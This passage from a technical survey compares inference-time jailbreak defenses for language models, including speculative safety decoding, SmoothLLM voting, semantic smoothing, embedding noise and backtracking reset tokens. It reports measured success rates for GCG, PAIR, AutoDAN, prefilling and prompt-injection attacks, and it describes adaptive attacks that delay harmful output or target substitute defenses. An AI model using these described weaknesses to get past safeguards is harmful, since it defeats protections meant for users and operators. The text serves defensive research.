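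The judge also makes both defenses look more effective than they are, because it matched refusal phrases in answers cut off after 32 tokens. Even by this measure, role-play prompts collected from the internet succeeded against SecDecoding 28% to 44% of the time.

The two small models can come from a different family than the large one. When Wang and colleagues used a Llama 3 pair to guide the Qwen2 models, they converted each token to text and split it again with the other model's vocabulary. Attack success rates ranged from 0% to 14%. If the two families prefer different refusal phrases, however, the converted signal may lower the probability of both.

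The effect on ordinary answers depended on the model. Qwen2-7B's scores barely changed, but the uncensored Llama 3 70B fell from 66.2% to 54.4% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 81.1% to 79.6%. None of the benchmarks focuses on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Without speculative decoding, SecDecoding slowed Qwen2-72B from 3.7 to 2.5 tokens per second and Llama 3 70B from 7.2 to 2.3. Speculative decoding with the safer twin as the draft model raised the speeds to 5.6 and 7.2. Wang and colleagues describe this acceleration as lossless in theory, but their published algorithm for it adds differences between probabilities rather than logits, so it does not exactly match the defense described above.

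### Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding

SSD uses one small model both to draft tokens and to steer the large model toward safety. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* reports experiments in which TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion weights, guided Vicuna-7B and the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. TinyLlama had been trained on recovery examples from Qi and colleagues, which teach a model to break off a harmful answer it has started. The small model can come from a different family, but it must share the large model's vocabulary.

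SSD applies SafeDecoding's mixing formula, with the small model as the expert. In early tests, no fixed strength worked well. A strong influence spoiled the large model's answers to math problems, which TinyLlama rarely solves, while a weak one gave too little protection against prefilling. SSD therefore switches between two modes:

- **Intersection** is for requests that seem harmless. SSD chooses among tokens that both models rank highly, but uses the large model's own top ten if its favorites are missing from that list. For Llama 2, $\alpha = 0.3$, so the large model's probabilities have a weight of 70%.
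- **Union** is for suspicious requests. SSD pools the top ten tokens of both models, which lets the small model introduce a refusal that the large one ranks low. Here $\alpha = 0.8$, so the small model has a weight of 80%.

The switch depends on how often the system accepts the small model's drafts. Because SSD decodes greedily, it accepts a drafted token only if that token is also the top choice after mixing. After every seven tokens, it computes the match ratio:

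$$\beta = \frac{\text{accepted draft tokens}}{7}$$

On a harmless request, both models tend to give similar answers, so the ratio is high. Under a jailbreak, the large model may start to comply while the small one tries to refuse, so the ratio falls. SSD begins in Intersection mode with a threshold of 0.6. It stays in that mode if the system accepts at least five of the first seven tokens, and otherwise switches to Union.

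The models agree more as an answer gets longer, so SSD lowers the threshold by 0.1 after each check that leaves the mode unchanged. After six such checks, or 42 tokens, the threshold reaches zero. SSD can then switch to Union only if it rejects all seven draft tokens in a group. This makes SSD less sensitive to answers that turn harmful late, although the small model still influences them in Intersection mode.

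Prefilling is the main test of SSD. The table gives the success rates after 40 prefilled tokens, with the language model Qwen-max as the judge. "Retrained" means the researchers applied the recovery training to the large model itself.

| Large model | No defense | SafeDecoding | SSD | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.6% | 33.3% | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 27.9% | 30.3% | 8.2% | not tested |
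| Vicuna-7B | 65.8% | 65.2% | 14.6% | 25.5% |

SafeDecoding, whose expert had no recovery training, made almost no difference. For Llama 2 7B, SSD did about as well as retraining, and for Vicuna it did better than retraining, without changing either large model.

SSD was weaker than SafeDecoding against other attacks on Vicuna. PAIR succeeded 18% of the time against SSD and 4% against SafeDecoding, while GCG succeeded 10% and 0% of the time, respectively. The paper suggests this is because TinyLlama and Vicuna differ too much in conversational style. If so, a shared vocabulary does not guarantee a good match between the small and large models.

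SSD hardly increased over-refusal. On XSTest, Llama 2 7B wrongly refused 20.0% of harmless requests without a defense, 20.8% with SSD and 28.4% with SafeDecoding. Math scores fell more. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Llama 2 13B scored 32.3% without a defense, 26.5% with SSD and 31.5% with SafeDecoding. A small draft model can evidently make a more capable model perform worse even on harmless requests. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, so these results do not show how SSD would affect a much stronger one.

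SSD cut the time per token by 8% for Vicuna, 11% for Llama 2 7B and 29% for Llama 2 13B. But the baseline in the speed comparisons for both SSD and SecDecoding is an undefended model that generates one token at a time. An operator who already uses speculative decoding would gain less speed from switching to either defense, and might lose some.

Both defenses also depend on a small model's ability to recognize harmful requests. Wang and colleagues warn that if the twin models miss a subtle harmful request, their predictions may differ too little to steer the large model. SSD has a similar weakness, since a jailbreak that also works on the small model would keep the match ratio high.

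### Contrast with a harmful model or prompt

Other methods get the signal from examples of unsafe behavior. In *SAFEINFER*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues combine two such steps. First they show the large model harmful questions paired with safe answers and average the activity of selected attention heads, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another. They add the resulting "safety vector" to the model's internal state at one layer when it answers a request.

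The second step requires another model, tuned on harmful answers. If $M(x)$ is the probability that the steered model gives token $x$, and $U(x)$ is the probability from the harmful model, SafeInfer computes

$$M(x) - \lambda\,\frac{\max\big(M(x),\,U(x)\big)}{Z}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength and $Z$ makes the fractions sum to one. Tokens that the steered model favors all shrink by the same factor, so their relative chances stay the same. Tokens that the harmful model favors lose more.

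On undisguised AdvBench requests, SafeInfer reduced harmful answers from 20.0% to 2.7% for Llama 2 and from 65.0% to 21.5% for Mistral. Most of the reduction for Llama 2 came from the decoding step, which lowered the rate to 1.9% when used alone, compared with 14.6% for the safety vector alone. The decoding step uses the harmful model, which has the same architecture as the base model, so SafeInfer saves little on tuning.

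Adversarial Contrastive Decoding, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses two opposite system prompts instead of a second tuned model. It optimizes one prompt to promote safe answers and the other to promote harmful ones. The large model then predicts each token under both prompts, and the method favors tokens that are more likely under the safe one. The large model must therefore make two predictions for each token.

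Banerjee and colleagues tested a simpler related method, Self-CD, which compares the model's predictions with and without a safety prompt. On AdvBench, it reduced harmful answers to 3.3% for Llama 2 but only to 31.8% for Mistral. This may be because comparing prompts can only strengthen safe behavior that the model already has.

### When faster decoding weakens safety

SSD and SecDecoding use a draft model trained to be safer. In ordinary speculative decoding, the small models are often much less safe than the large ones. This does no harm as long as the system applies the exact acceptance rule, but some methods loosen the rule to run faster by accepting more drafts.

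Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six of these methods in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*. One adds a constant to the acceptance probability. In the earlier example, adding 0.2 raises the chance of accepting "Sure" from 0.6 to 0.8, so the word appears 40% of the time instead of 30%. If the draft model complies with harmful requests more often than the large model does, the final answer also becomes more likely to comply.

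The draft models were far less safe than the large models. On a set of 200 jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 80.5% of the time on Qwen3-0.6B and 10.5% on Qwen3-8B, the large model it drafted for. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the large model's advantage each method kept, on a scale from 0 (the draft model's level) to 1 (the large model's level). The table converts their averages into attack success rates and includes prompt injections, in which an attacker adds instructions that conflict with the model's assigned task. The last two columns show the effect of SecureSD, Zhang and colleagues' proposed fix.

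| Attack and large model | Large model alone | Loosened rule | SecureSD, first token | SecureSD, first 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, Qwen3-8B | 11% | 26% | 7% | 6% |
| Jailbreaks, Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 34% | 31% | 8% |
| Prompt injections, Qwen3-8B | 18% | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Prompt injections, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 36% | 28% | 25% |

The loosened rule more than doubled the success rate of every attack in the table, while GSM8K scores fell only from 93% to 90% for Qwen3 and from 82% to 79% for Llama. Safety often began to decline when the system accepted about 30% of drafted tokens, while for several methods math and coding scores held up until about 70%. An operator who checked only answer quality could miss the decline in safety.

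Small differences in the table mean little. The exact rule should reproduce the large model's behavior, but jailbreaks succeeded on Llama about 16% of the time under that rule, compared with 9% for the model alone. The rise to 34% is much larger than this gap.

To explain why safety suffers first, Zhang and colleagues derive a limit on how much a loosened rule can change the average score on a task:

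$$|\text{change in score}| \le \min\left(1, \sum_t D_t\, I_t\right)$$

$D_t$ measures how far the rule moves the next-token distribution at position $t$ away from the large model's. $I_t$ is the largest change in the expected final score that the choice of token at that position can cause. In the reported measurements, $D_t$ was largest at the first few tokens. For jailbreaks and prompt injections, $I_t$ was also largest there, while in math and coding it was spread more evenly over the answer.

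SecureSD applies the exact rule to the first $L$ tokens and the loosened rule to the rest. Applying the exact rule to one token restored Qwen3's lost resistance to jailbreaks, but Llama needed four. With four tokens, Llama's average speedup over ordinary decoding on jailbreaks fell by only 0.008, from about 1.74 times. Zhang and colleagues also tried a gradual transition between the rules, which gave similar protection but slowed decoding more. They recommend choosing $L$ with a small test set, or using a relatively large value if none is available.

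An attacker who knows about SecureSD can try to delay the harmful part of the answer until the loosened rule applies. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 200 prompt injections but no jailbreaks. They used a protected opening of 12 tokens ($L = 12$), much longer than the default of one. SecureSD reduced the success rate from 58.5% to 39.5% on Qwen3 and from 64% to 45% on Llama. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when the beginning is closer to the large model's own answer, later harmful drafts are less likely to pass.

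Reviewers for the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy called SecureSD's security guarantees and adaptive tests a good first step, but limited overall. Zhang and colleagues replied that SecureSD addresses only the weakness that loosened acceptance introduces, and agreed that future work should test more varied adaptive attacks. The large model's own vulnerabilities remain, and in the adaptive test they alone allowed 37.5% of the attacks on Qwen3 and 42% of those on Llama to succeed.

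## SmoothLLM and voting over altered prompts

SmoothLLM sends several altered copies of a prompt to the model, compares the finished answers and returns one of them. Unlike SafeDecoding and similar methods, it does not change the probabilities from which the model picks its tokens.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) developed *SmoothLLM* after noticing that GCG suffixes are brittle. GCG searches for an exact string of characters, and changing a small share of them often cut the attack's success rate by more than a factor of ten. *SmoothLLM* applies randomized smoothing to prompts. Randomized smoothing was used to protect image classifiers by adding random noise to many copies of an image and taking a majority vote over the predicted labels.

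### How the vote works

SmoothLLM takes these steps:

1. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt and randomly changes $q$ percent of the characters in each.
2. The model answers every copy.
3. A judge marks each answer as jailbroken or safe.
4. If the share of jailbroken answers exceeds a threshold $\gamma$, the vote is "jailbroken". Otherwise it is "safe".
5. SmoothLLM picks a random answer that agrees with the vote and returns it.

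SmoothLLM can change the characters in three ways. A swap replaces characters at random positions throughout the prompt with random ones from an alphabet of 100. A patch replaces an unbroken run of characters, and an insertion adds random characters after randomly chosen ones. For a prompt of 200 characters and $q = 10$, a swap changes 20 scattered characters and a patch changes 20 in a row. SmoothLLM alters the whole prompt because the defender doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where it starts.

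SmoothLLM can return an answer marked "jailbroken" because that label doesn't always mean the answer is harmful. For GCG, Robey and colleagues used a judge that checks for refusal phrases, so it also marks every ordinary helpful answer as jailbroken. The vote is therefore between answering and refusing, and a harmless request gets an answer because the model answers most of its altered copies. If the judge could reliably detect harmful content, an operator could block the harmful answers.

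Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a single altered copy defeats the attack. SmoothLLM alters each copy independently, so with $\gamma = 1/2$ the vote defeats the attack with probability

$$\sum_{j=0}^{\lfloor N/2\rfloor}\binom{N}{j}(1-\alpha)^{j}\,\alpha^{N-j}$$

Here $j$ is the number of jailbroken answers. With ten copies, the attacker needs at least six jailbroken answers, since a tie counts as safe. If each copy defeats the attack with probability 0.8, the vote defeats it with probability 0.99. If the probability per copy is 0.4, the vote's drops to 0.37.

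| Chance that one copy defeats the attack | Vote of 2 | Vote of 10 | Vote of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 37% | 24% |
| 50% | 75% | 62% | 59% |
| 60% | 84% | 83% | 87% |
| 80% | 96% | 99% | 99.9% |

Voting strengthens whichever tendency a single altered copy already has. With ten copies, voting improves protection if each copy has more than about a 42% chance of blocking the attack. This threshold is slightly below half because a tie counts as blocked. Below it, voting protects less than a single altered copy would, and adding copies weakens protection further.

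When the vote has only two copies, the attack must succeed on both. This helps explain why Robey and colleagues saw such a large drop in attack success from one extra query. With two copies and 10% of characters swapped, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna-13B and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2 7B. The same rule makes a harmless request more likely to be refused, since one refusal decides the vote.

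### The guarantee and what it assumes

The formula is only useful to an operator who knows $\alpha$. To calculate it, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack's suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least $k$ characters of the suffix change and succeeds otherwise. Then $\alpha$ is the chance that random changes alter at least $k$ characters of the suffix, which depends only on the lengths of the prompt and the suffix, the size of the alphabet and $q$.

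The attack prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. Suppose $k = 5$. Swapping 5% of the characters changes eight, and four or five of those will usually be in the suffix. A single copy then defeats the attack 51% of the time, and a vote of ten does so about 66% of the time. Swapping 10% changes 16 characters, so a single copy succeeds 99% of the time and the vote is almost certain to succeed. Doubling $q$ helps far more here than doubling the number of copies, which would leave the vote's chance of success at about 64%.

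This guarantee covers attacks that append a suffix, and only if the operator knows $k$. Nobody can read $k$ off an attack that has not arrived yet. The assumption is also too strict, because it requires the success rate to drop to exactly zero once $k$ characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured what happens instead, using GCG and PAIR prompts on the 7B versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate declined gradually. For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, they fitted the curve

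$$\text{success rate}(k) \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

The curve gives 15% after two changed characters, 4.4% after six and 2.0% after ten, and it never falls below 1.3%. If some attacks survive $k$ changes, the old guarantee overstates the protection. Kumarappan and Mehrotra nevertheless call the old assumption "overly conservative", a phrase that in security normally describes a guarantee that understates it.

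Their certificate, published in November 2025, replaces the assumption with a weaker one. A suffix is "$(k, \varepsilon)$-unstable" if the attack succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero restores the requirement that every such attack fails. For swaps, the new assumption gives a lower limit on $\alpha$:

$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr(X \ge k)$$

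Here $X$ is the number of replaced characters that lie in the suffix. If the prompt has $n$ characters, $s$ of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM replaces $r$, then $X = i$ with probability $\binom{s}{i}\binom{n-s}{r-i}\big/\binom{n}{r}$. The operator puts the resulting $\alpha$ into the voting formula.

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organization wants to stop 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2 and accepts $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The fitted curve drops below 5% at $k = 6$. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and $q = 10$, the limit gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.93 or higher. They conclude that ten copies are usually enough. By the formula, two copies would already reach 99%, so the number of votes is hardly what limits the defense.

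The weak point is $\varepsilon$, because the definition concerns a single suffix while the fitted curve describes success rates over many attack prompts. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix survives one alteration in 20, in which case the vote would stop nearly all of them. It could also mean that one suffix in 20 survives every alteration. The vote would stop none of those, however many copies the operator ran, and an attacker who found one could keep using it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume an attacker who does not adapt to the defense, and they caution that their curves may not carry over to other attacks or models.

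### Why PAIR survives where GCG fails

Robey and colleagues compared SmoothLLM with a perplexity filter, which rejects improbable-looking text, on requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. They made ten copies of each prompt and changed 5% of the characters in each copy. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attack | Defense | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
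| GCG | None | 58% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR | None | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81% | 4% | 15% | 43% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% |

SmoothLLM stopped nearly all GCG attacks, but so did the filter, which needs much less compute. SmoothLLM did better than the filter against PAIR, but the attack still succeeded almost half the time on Vicuna. The paper's text gives a 29-fold reduction for PAIR on GPT-3.5, whereas its own table shows a sixfold one. Robey and colleagues tried a range of settings and reported the best combination as their headline results, but an operator has to choose the settings before the attack arrives.

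PAIR prompts are ordinary prose that persuades the model with a story or a pretext, and a model can still understand them with a few typos. Changing enough characters to obscure the story would make harmless requests unreadable too. At high values of $q$, the model often replied that the question consisted of unrelated words and symbols. A judge that matches phrases counts such a reply as a jailbreak, which is why the measured success rate sometimes rose with $q$ when there were few copies.

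Even small changes hurt ordinary answers. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's score fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and 5% of characters patched. With two copies and swaps, it fell to 55.1%. Part of the problem is that SmoothLLM returns an answer to a garbled prompt. Robey and colleagues tried a variant that answers the original prompt instead and raises $\gamma$ to $(N-1)/N$, so one safe answer in ten makes the vote "safe". As they describe it, the variant returns the original prompt's answer when the vote is "safe", which would give an attacker the answer the defense should withhold. They probably meant to refuse if any copy leads to a refusal and answer the original prompt otherwise. They report similar protection against GCG and PAIR, and no loss on an instruction-following benchmark.

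Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker has to do most of the computation, since GCG needs about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix and SmoothLLM needs at most about 20 to defend against it. But an attacker can reuse a suffix, while the operator has to run the extra queries on every request, including harmless ones. Running the copies in parallel avoids much of the delay. On Vicuna, a swap defense took 3.7 seconds per prompt with two copies and 4.2 seconds with ten.

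The SmoothLLM paper also tests an adaptive version of GCG. SmoothLLM's random character changes provide no gradients for the search, so the attack optimizes suffixes against a substitute defense that changes tokens instead, then uses them against SmoothLLM itself. These suffixes worked no better than ordinary GCG suffixes. This is weak evidence of safety, because the attack may have failed only because the substitute was too different from SmoothLLM.

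### Rewriting the prompt

Semantic smoothing also uses a vote, but it changes the prompt's wording instead of its characters. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) have the model itself rewrite the prompt in one of seven ways: correct the spelling, put the verbs in the past tense, substitute synonyms, translate, summarize, paraphrase, or convert it to a structured format. A summary can drop the fictional framing that made a PAIR prompt persuasive. Correcting the spelling does little to such a prompt but destroys much of a GCG suffix.

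Ji and colleagues trained a small network to choose the rewrite for each prompt, rewarding it when the model refused an attack or answered a harmless request correctly. After training, the network favored summaries and reformatting for attacks and lighter changes, such as spelling correction, for harmless requests. In effect, it learned to distinguish attacks from harmless requests, and some of the improvement may come from that ability rather than from the voting.

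The table shows results for Vicuna-13B on 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. It also includes erase-and-check, a defense that deletes parts of the prompt and checks what remains. The last column gives the share of formatting and similar constraints that the model met on harmless instructions.

| Defense | PAIR, static | PAIR, adaptive | AutoDAN, static | AutoDAN, adaptive | Instructions followed |
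|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 100% | 90% | 46.8% |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 46% | 48% | 56% | 56% | 18.7% |
| Semantic smoothing | 20% | 34% | 26% | 42% | 44.2% |
| Erase-and-check | 10% | 28% | 2% | 60% | 22.9% |

The static and adaptive columns have different baselines, so the difference between them understates how much adapting helps the attacker. Semantic smoothing stopped 80% of the static PAIR attacks that worked on the undefended model, but the adaptive search still succeeded almost half as often as it did with no defense. The method only slightly lowered Vicuna's score on harmless instructions, but Llama 2's score fell from 44.7% to 31.1%, even though the network had trained on other prompts from the same benchmark.

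Paraphrasing has no formal guarantee because no known measure predicts when a paraphrase will break an attack, as the number of changed characters does for character edits. The voting formula still applies, but only if the operator can estimate $\alpha$ by experiment. Each copy takes one model call for the paraphrase and one for the answer, so $N$ copies need $2N$ calls, plus another $N$ if a language model serves as the judge.

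The rewrites also suggest that attacks on characters and attacks on meaning overlap. When Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts, 83 of the gibberish suffixes became recognizable instructions, such as a demand for a certain output format, tone or role. They then showed people two such paraphrases and the model's response to one of the original prompts. People matched the response to the correct paraphrase 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. GCG may therefore find strings that already have meaning for the model, although its attacks depend far more on exact spelling than PAIR's do.

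### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, filters prompts instead of voting over answers. It searches parts of the prompt for a harmful request that added text may be disguising. According to *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026), it guarantees that an attack up to a certain strength cannot make the filter mislabel a harmful prompt as safe. Unlike SmoothLLM's guarantee, this one does not rely on an assumption about how brittle the attack is.

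Erase-and-check depends on the attack staying within the limit. In tests by Ji and colleagues on Vicuna, AutoDAN succeeded against it 2% of the time when static and 60% when adaptive, the largest jump in the table. The number of checks also grows with prompt length, which Robey and colleagues consider unworkable for most jailbreaks. The filter also rejects many harmless prompts, which explains its low score on ordinary instructions.

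### Noise inside the model

A model converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, before processing it. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) present RESTA, a defense that adds random noise to these numbers and leaves the text unchanged. They hoped the noise would disrupt an attack while preserving more of the prompt's meaning than typos do. RESTA alters only the user's part of the input, since an attacker cannot change the system prompt.

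RESTA also votes earlier than SmoothLLM. It runs ten noisy copies of the prompt in parallel and finds the most probable next token for each. The most common of these becomes the next token of the answer for all ten copies. After 20 tokens the voting stops, and the model finishes the answer from the original prompt without noise. RESTA therefore needs no judge, but the operator must have access to the model's internals. Like SafeDecoding, it depends on the model continuing to refuse once it has begun.

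The short span limits the extra computation. For an answer of 150 tokens, the model computes 200 next-token distributions for the first 20 tokens and 130 for the rest, about 2.2 times the normal number. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the ratio is below 1.2. SmoothLLM with ten copies always generates ten full answers.

Hase and colleagues tested RESTA on existing attack prompts from JailbreakBench, with Llama 3 70B as the judge. The noise in the GCG and PAIR rows stretches or shrinks each embedding without changing its direction. The quality score is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers over a fixed set of reference answers.

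| Attack on Vicuna-13B | Defense | Attack success | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 94% | 61.5% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 7% | 27.8% |
| GCG | RESTA, moderate noise | 9% | 57.7% |
| GCG | RESTA, strong noise | 2% | 50.3% |
| PAIR | None | 84% | 61.5% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 66% | 27.8% |
| PAIR | RESTA, weak noise | 50% | 60.5% |
| PAIR | RESTA, strong noise | 30% | 50.3% |

At similar protection against GCG, RESTA preserved far more of the answers' quality than SmoothLLM. A hybrid that kept the token-by-token vote but altered characters instead of adding noise to the embeddings let through 44% of the GCG prompts, so most of the gain comes from the embedding noise. However, the quality score is lenient. On a benchmark with strictly checkable instructions, strong noise lowered Vicuna's score from 47% to 27.5%, close to SmoothLLM's 24%.

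The comparison also includes an attack that improves a prompt by random search. Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM reduced this attack's success rate to near zero. Hase and colleagues cite JailbreakBench figures for SmoothLLM that agree for Llama 2, where the attack succeeded 0% of the time, but not for Vicuna, where it succeeded 68% of the time. With RESTA, the rate on Vicuna was 44%. An attack's brittleness evidently depends on the model as well as on the attack.

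In image classification, randomized smoothing comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the result. Hase and colleagues offer no such proof for RESTA and did not test attacks designed for it. Their results apply to fixed prompts that attackers had optimized for other targets.

### Disrupting the prompt, then repairing it

Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing, which Lin and colleagues published in May 2026, first damages each copy of the prompt by changing characters or whole words, then has a model rewrite the result with one of the seven operations from semantic smoothing. The damage breaks up a brittle suffix, and the rewrite restores normal text that the model can handle. If most copies lead to an answer, the system answers the original prompt. Otherwise it returns one of the refusals.

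With the usual ten copies, this takes ten calls for the rewrites and ten for the answers, plus one more when the system accepts the request. Lin and colleagues measured 7.7 seconds for ten copies and 0.7 seconds for one, an elevenfold increase, though they say the overhead is not significant. Two copies took 1.6 seconds and kept GCG's success rate at 1% or less on Llama 2, but they report this setting only for GCG.

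The "guaranteed" in the title refers to a theorem about voting. It states that the vote defeats an attack with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ if each copy does so with probability

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the vote's allowed failure rate, whereas in Kumarappan and Mehrotra's certificate it is the survival rate of a single copy. The theorem covers any attack and any way of altering the prompt because it takes $\alpha$ as given. It does not establish how often a damaged and repaired prompt leads to a refusal, which is what an operator would want guaranteed. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but for ten copies and 95% protection it requires $\alpha \ge 0.89$, while the exact sum requires only about 0.70.

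They then derive how much of the prompt the defense must disrupt, assuming that $\alpha$ rises by at least a fixed amount with every additional percent of disruption. They call this rate a Lipschitz constant, but such a constant normally limits how fast a function can change and cannot ensure that it rises at all. The required amount of disruption is therefore another assumption about the attack, much like $k$ in SmoothLLM's guarantee.

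The table shows experimental results for Qwen2.5-7B, the most recent of the four models tested. Both semantic smoothing and the new method use the learned choice of rewrites. AutoDAN-Turbo is a later attack that combines several jailbreak strategies.

| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | PAIR, adaptive | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 32% | 60% | – | 61.6% |
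| SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 53% | 28% | 31.3% |
| Erase-and-check | 10.3% | 6% | 34% | 6% | 34.4% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.4% | 14% | 46% | 16% | 56.2% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 1.0% | 10% | 38% | 12% | 58.0% |

SmoothLLM stopped only about a third of the GCG attacks that worked on Qwen2.5, but more than 90% of those that worked on Vicuna and Llama 2 in the same study. The brittleness of GCG attacks, which inspired the defense, is less pronounced on Qwen2.5. Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing beat semantic smoothing against every attack and reduced performance less on ordinary instructions, although several of the differences are small. Erase-and-check did better against PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo but reduced helpfulness much more. None of the defenses stopped half of the AutoDAN-Turbo attacks that worked on the undefended model.

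The adaptive test used only PAIR. Lin and colleagues argue that only black-box attacks can adapt to their defense because it provides no gradients. But SmoothLLM provides no gradients either, and Robey and colleagues still attacked it with GCG by using a substitute. Ji and colleagues ran AutoDAN directly against semantic smoothing, and it succeeded more often than adaptive PAIR on both models they tested.

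## The reset token that discards an unsafe start

A model can check a single answer while writing it, rather than comparing several as smoothing defenses do, and discard an unsafe beginning. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to do this with a reset token, which marks everything the model has written so far as unsafe.

Safety training usually aims to prevent a model from generating any harmful text. Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University assumed that some will always appear, because nobody can train a model on every possible prompt. They expected that a model could more easily recognize harm in text it has already written than predict it from the prompt.

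### How a reset works

Suppose a user asks for a threatening letter and the model starts to write one. After a few words, it produces the reset token, followed by a refusal. The application deletes everything up to and including the reset token and returns only the refusal. With the recovery training of Qi and colleagues, the harmful beginning stays in the response. If the model never produces the reset token, the user gets the whole answer.

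The discarded text stays in context while the model writes its new answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this helps, because the text gives the model evidence of harm. But the jailbreak prompt also stays in context, and can influence the second answer as it did the first.

The method is designed for at most one reset per answer. In the rare case that the model resets more than once, the application keeps only the text after the last reset.

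### Training the model to reset

Training has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples. Each safety example consists of a request $x$, a safe answer $y^+$ and an unsafe answer $y^-$. Zhang and colleagues cut the unsafe answer at random points until Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the opening unsafe. This gives an unsafe start $u$ that contains a recognizable sign of harm. The loss is

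$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(r \oplus y^+ \mid x \oplus u)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reset token, $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text, and $p_\theta(a \mid b)$ is the probability that the model generates $a$ given $b$. The first term trains the model to follow an unsafe start with a reset and a safe answer. The second trains it on safe answers in the ordinary way.

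The unsafe start $u$ appears only to the right of the bar, so the model conditions on it but isn't trained to generate it. If $u$ were on the left, training would raise the probability of harmful openings, and the model would learn to write one before correcting itself.

The second stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of responses to make one more likely relative to the other. One kind of pair teaches the model when to reset and the other when not to:

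| Lesson | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Reset after an unsafe start | Unsafe start, reset, safe answer | The complete unsafe answer |
| Don't interrupt a safe answer | The complete safe answer | Safe start, reset, unsafe answer |

DPO doesn't reward the unsafe start either. Its loss depends on the difference between two quantities, one for each response in the pair:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(\text{preferred} \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\text{preferred} \mid x)} \;-\; \log\frac{p_\theta(\text{rejected} \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected} \mid x)}$$

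where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage. In the first kind of pair both responses begin with the same unsafe words, which add the same amount to both terms and cancel out. Only the choice that follows them affects the loss.

The second kind of pair is less precise because its rejected response both resets unnecessarily and ends in harmful text. A model can therefore lower the loss by avoiding harmful text after a reset, without becoming much less likely to reset. Zhang and colleagues mention but did not try a cleaner alternative, in which the rejected response resets from one safe answer to another.

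The small training set had 1,367 safety pairs and 12,260 pairs of ordinary conversation. In early experiments, an even split between the two made the models much less helpful without making them meaningfully safer.

### Results on undisguised requests

Zhang and colleagues trained two base models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with and without resets on the same data. They sent each model 1,033 harmful requests from AdvBench and three similar collections, generated responses with greedy decoding, and used Llama Guard 2 to judge them.

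| Model | Training | Unsafe responses | Responses with a reset | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Fine-tuning, ordinary | 5.3% | – | 6.67 |
| Llama | Fine-tuning, with resets | 4.8% | 0.2% | 6.82 |
| Llama | Fine-tuning and DPO, ordinary | 5.2% | – | 6.68 |
| Llama | Fine-tuning and DPO, with resets | 1.5% | 49.9% | 7.12 |
| Gemma | Fine-tuning, ordinary | 10.6% | – | 5.05 |
| Gemma | Fine-tuning, with resets | 9.0% | 2.4% | 4.88 |
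| Gemma | Fine-tuning and DPO, ordinary | 10.8% | – | 5.20 |
| Gemma | Fine-tuning and DPO, with resets | 6.1% | 60.6% | 4.96 |

With both stages, resets cut Llama's unsafe responses from about 54 to 16. The paper's abstract calls this model four times safer and gives its baseline as 6.1%, but in the results table 6.1% is Gemma's rate with resets. Measured against the table's baselines of 5.2% and 5.3%, Llama is about 3.5 times safer.

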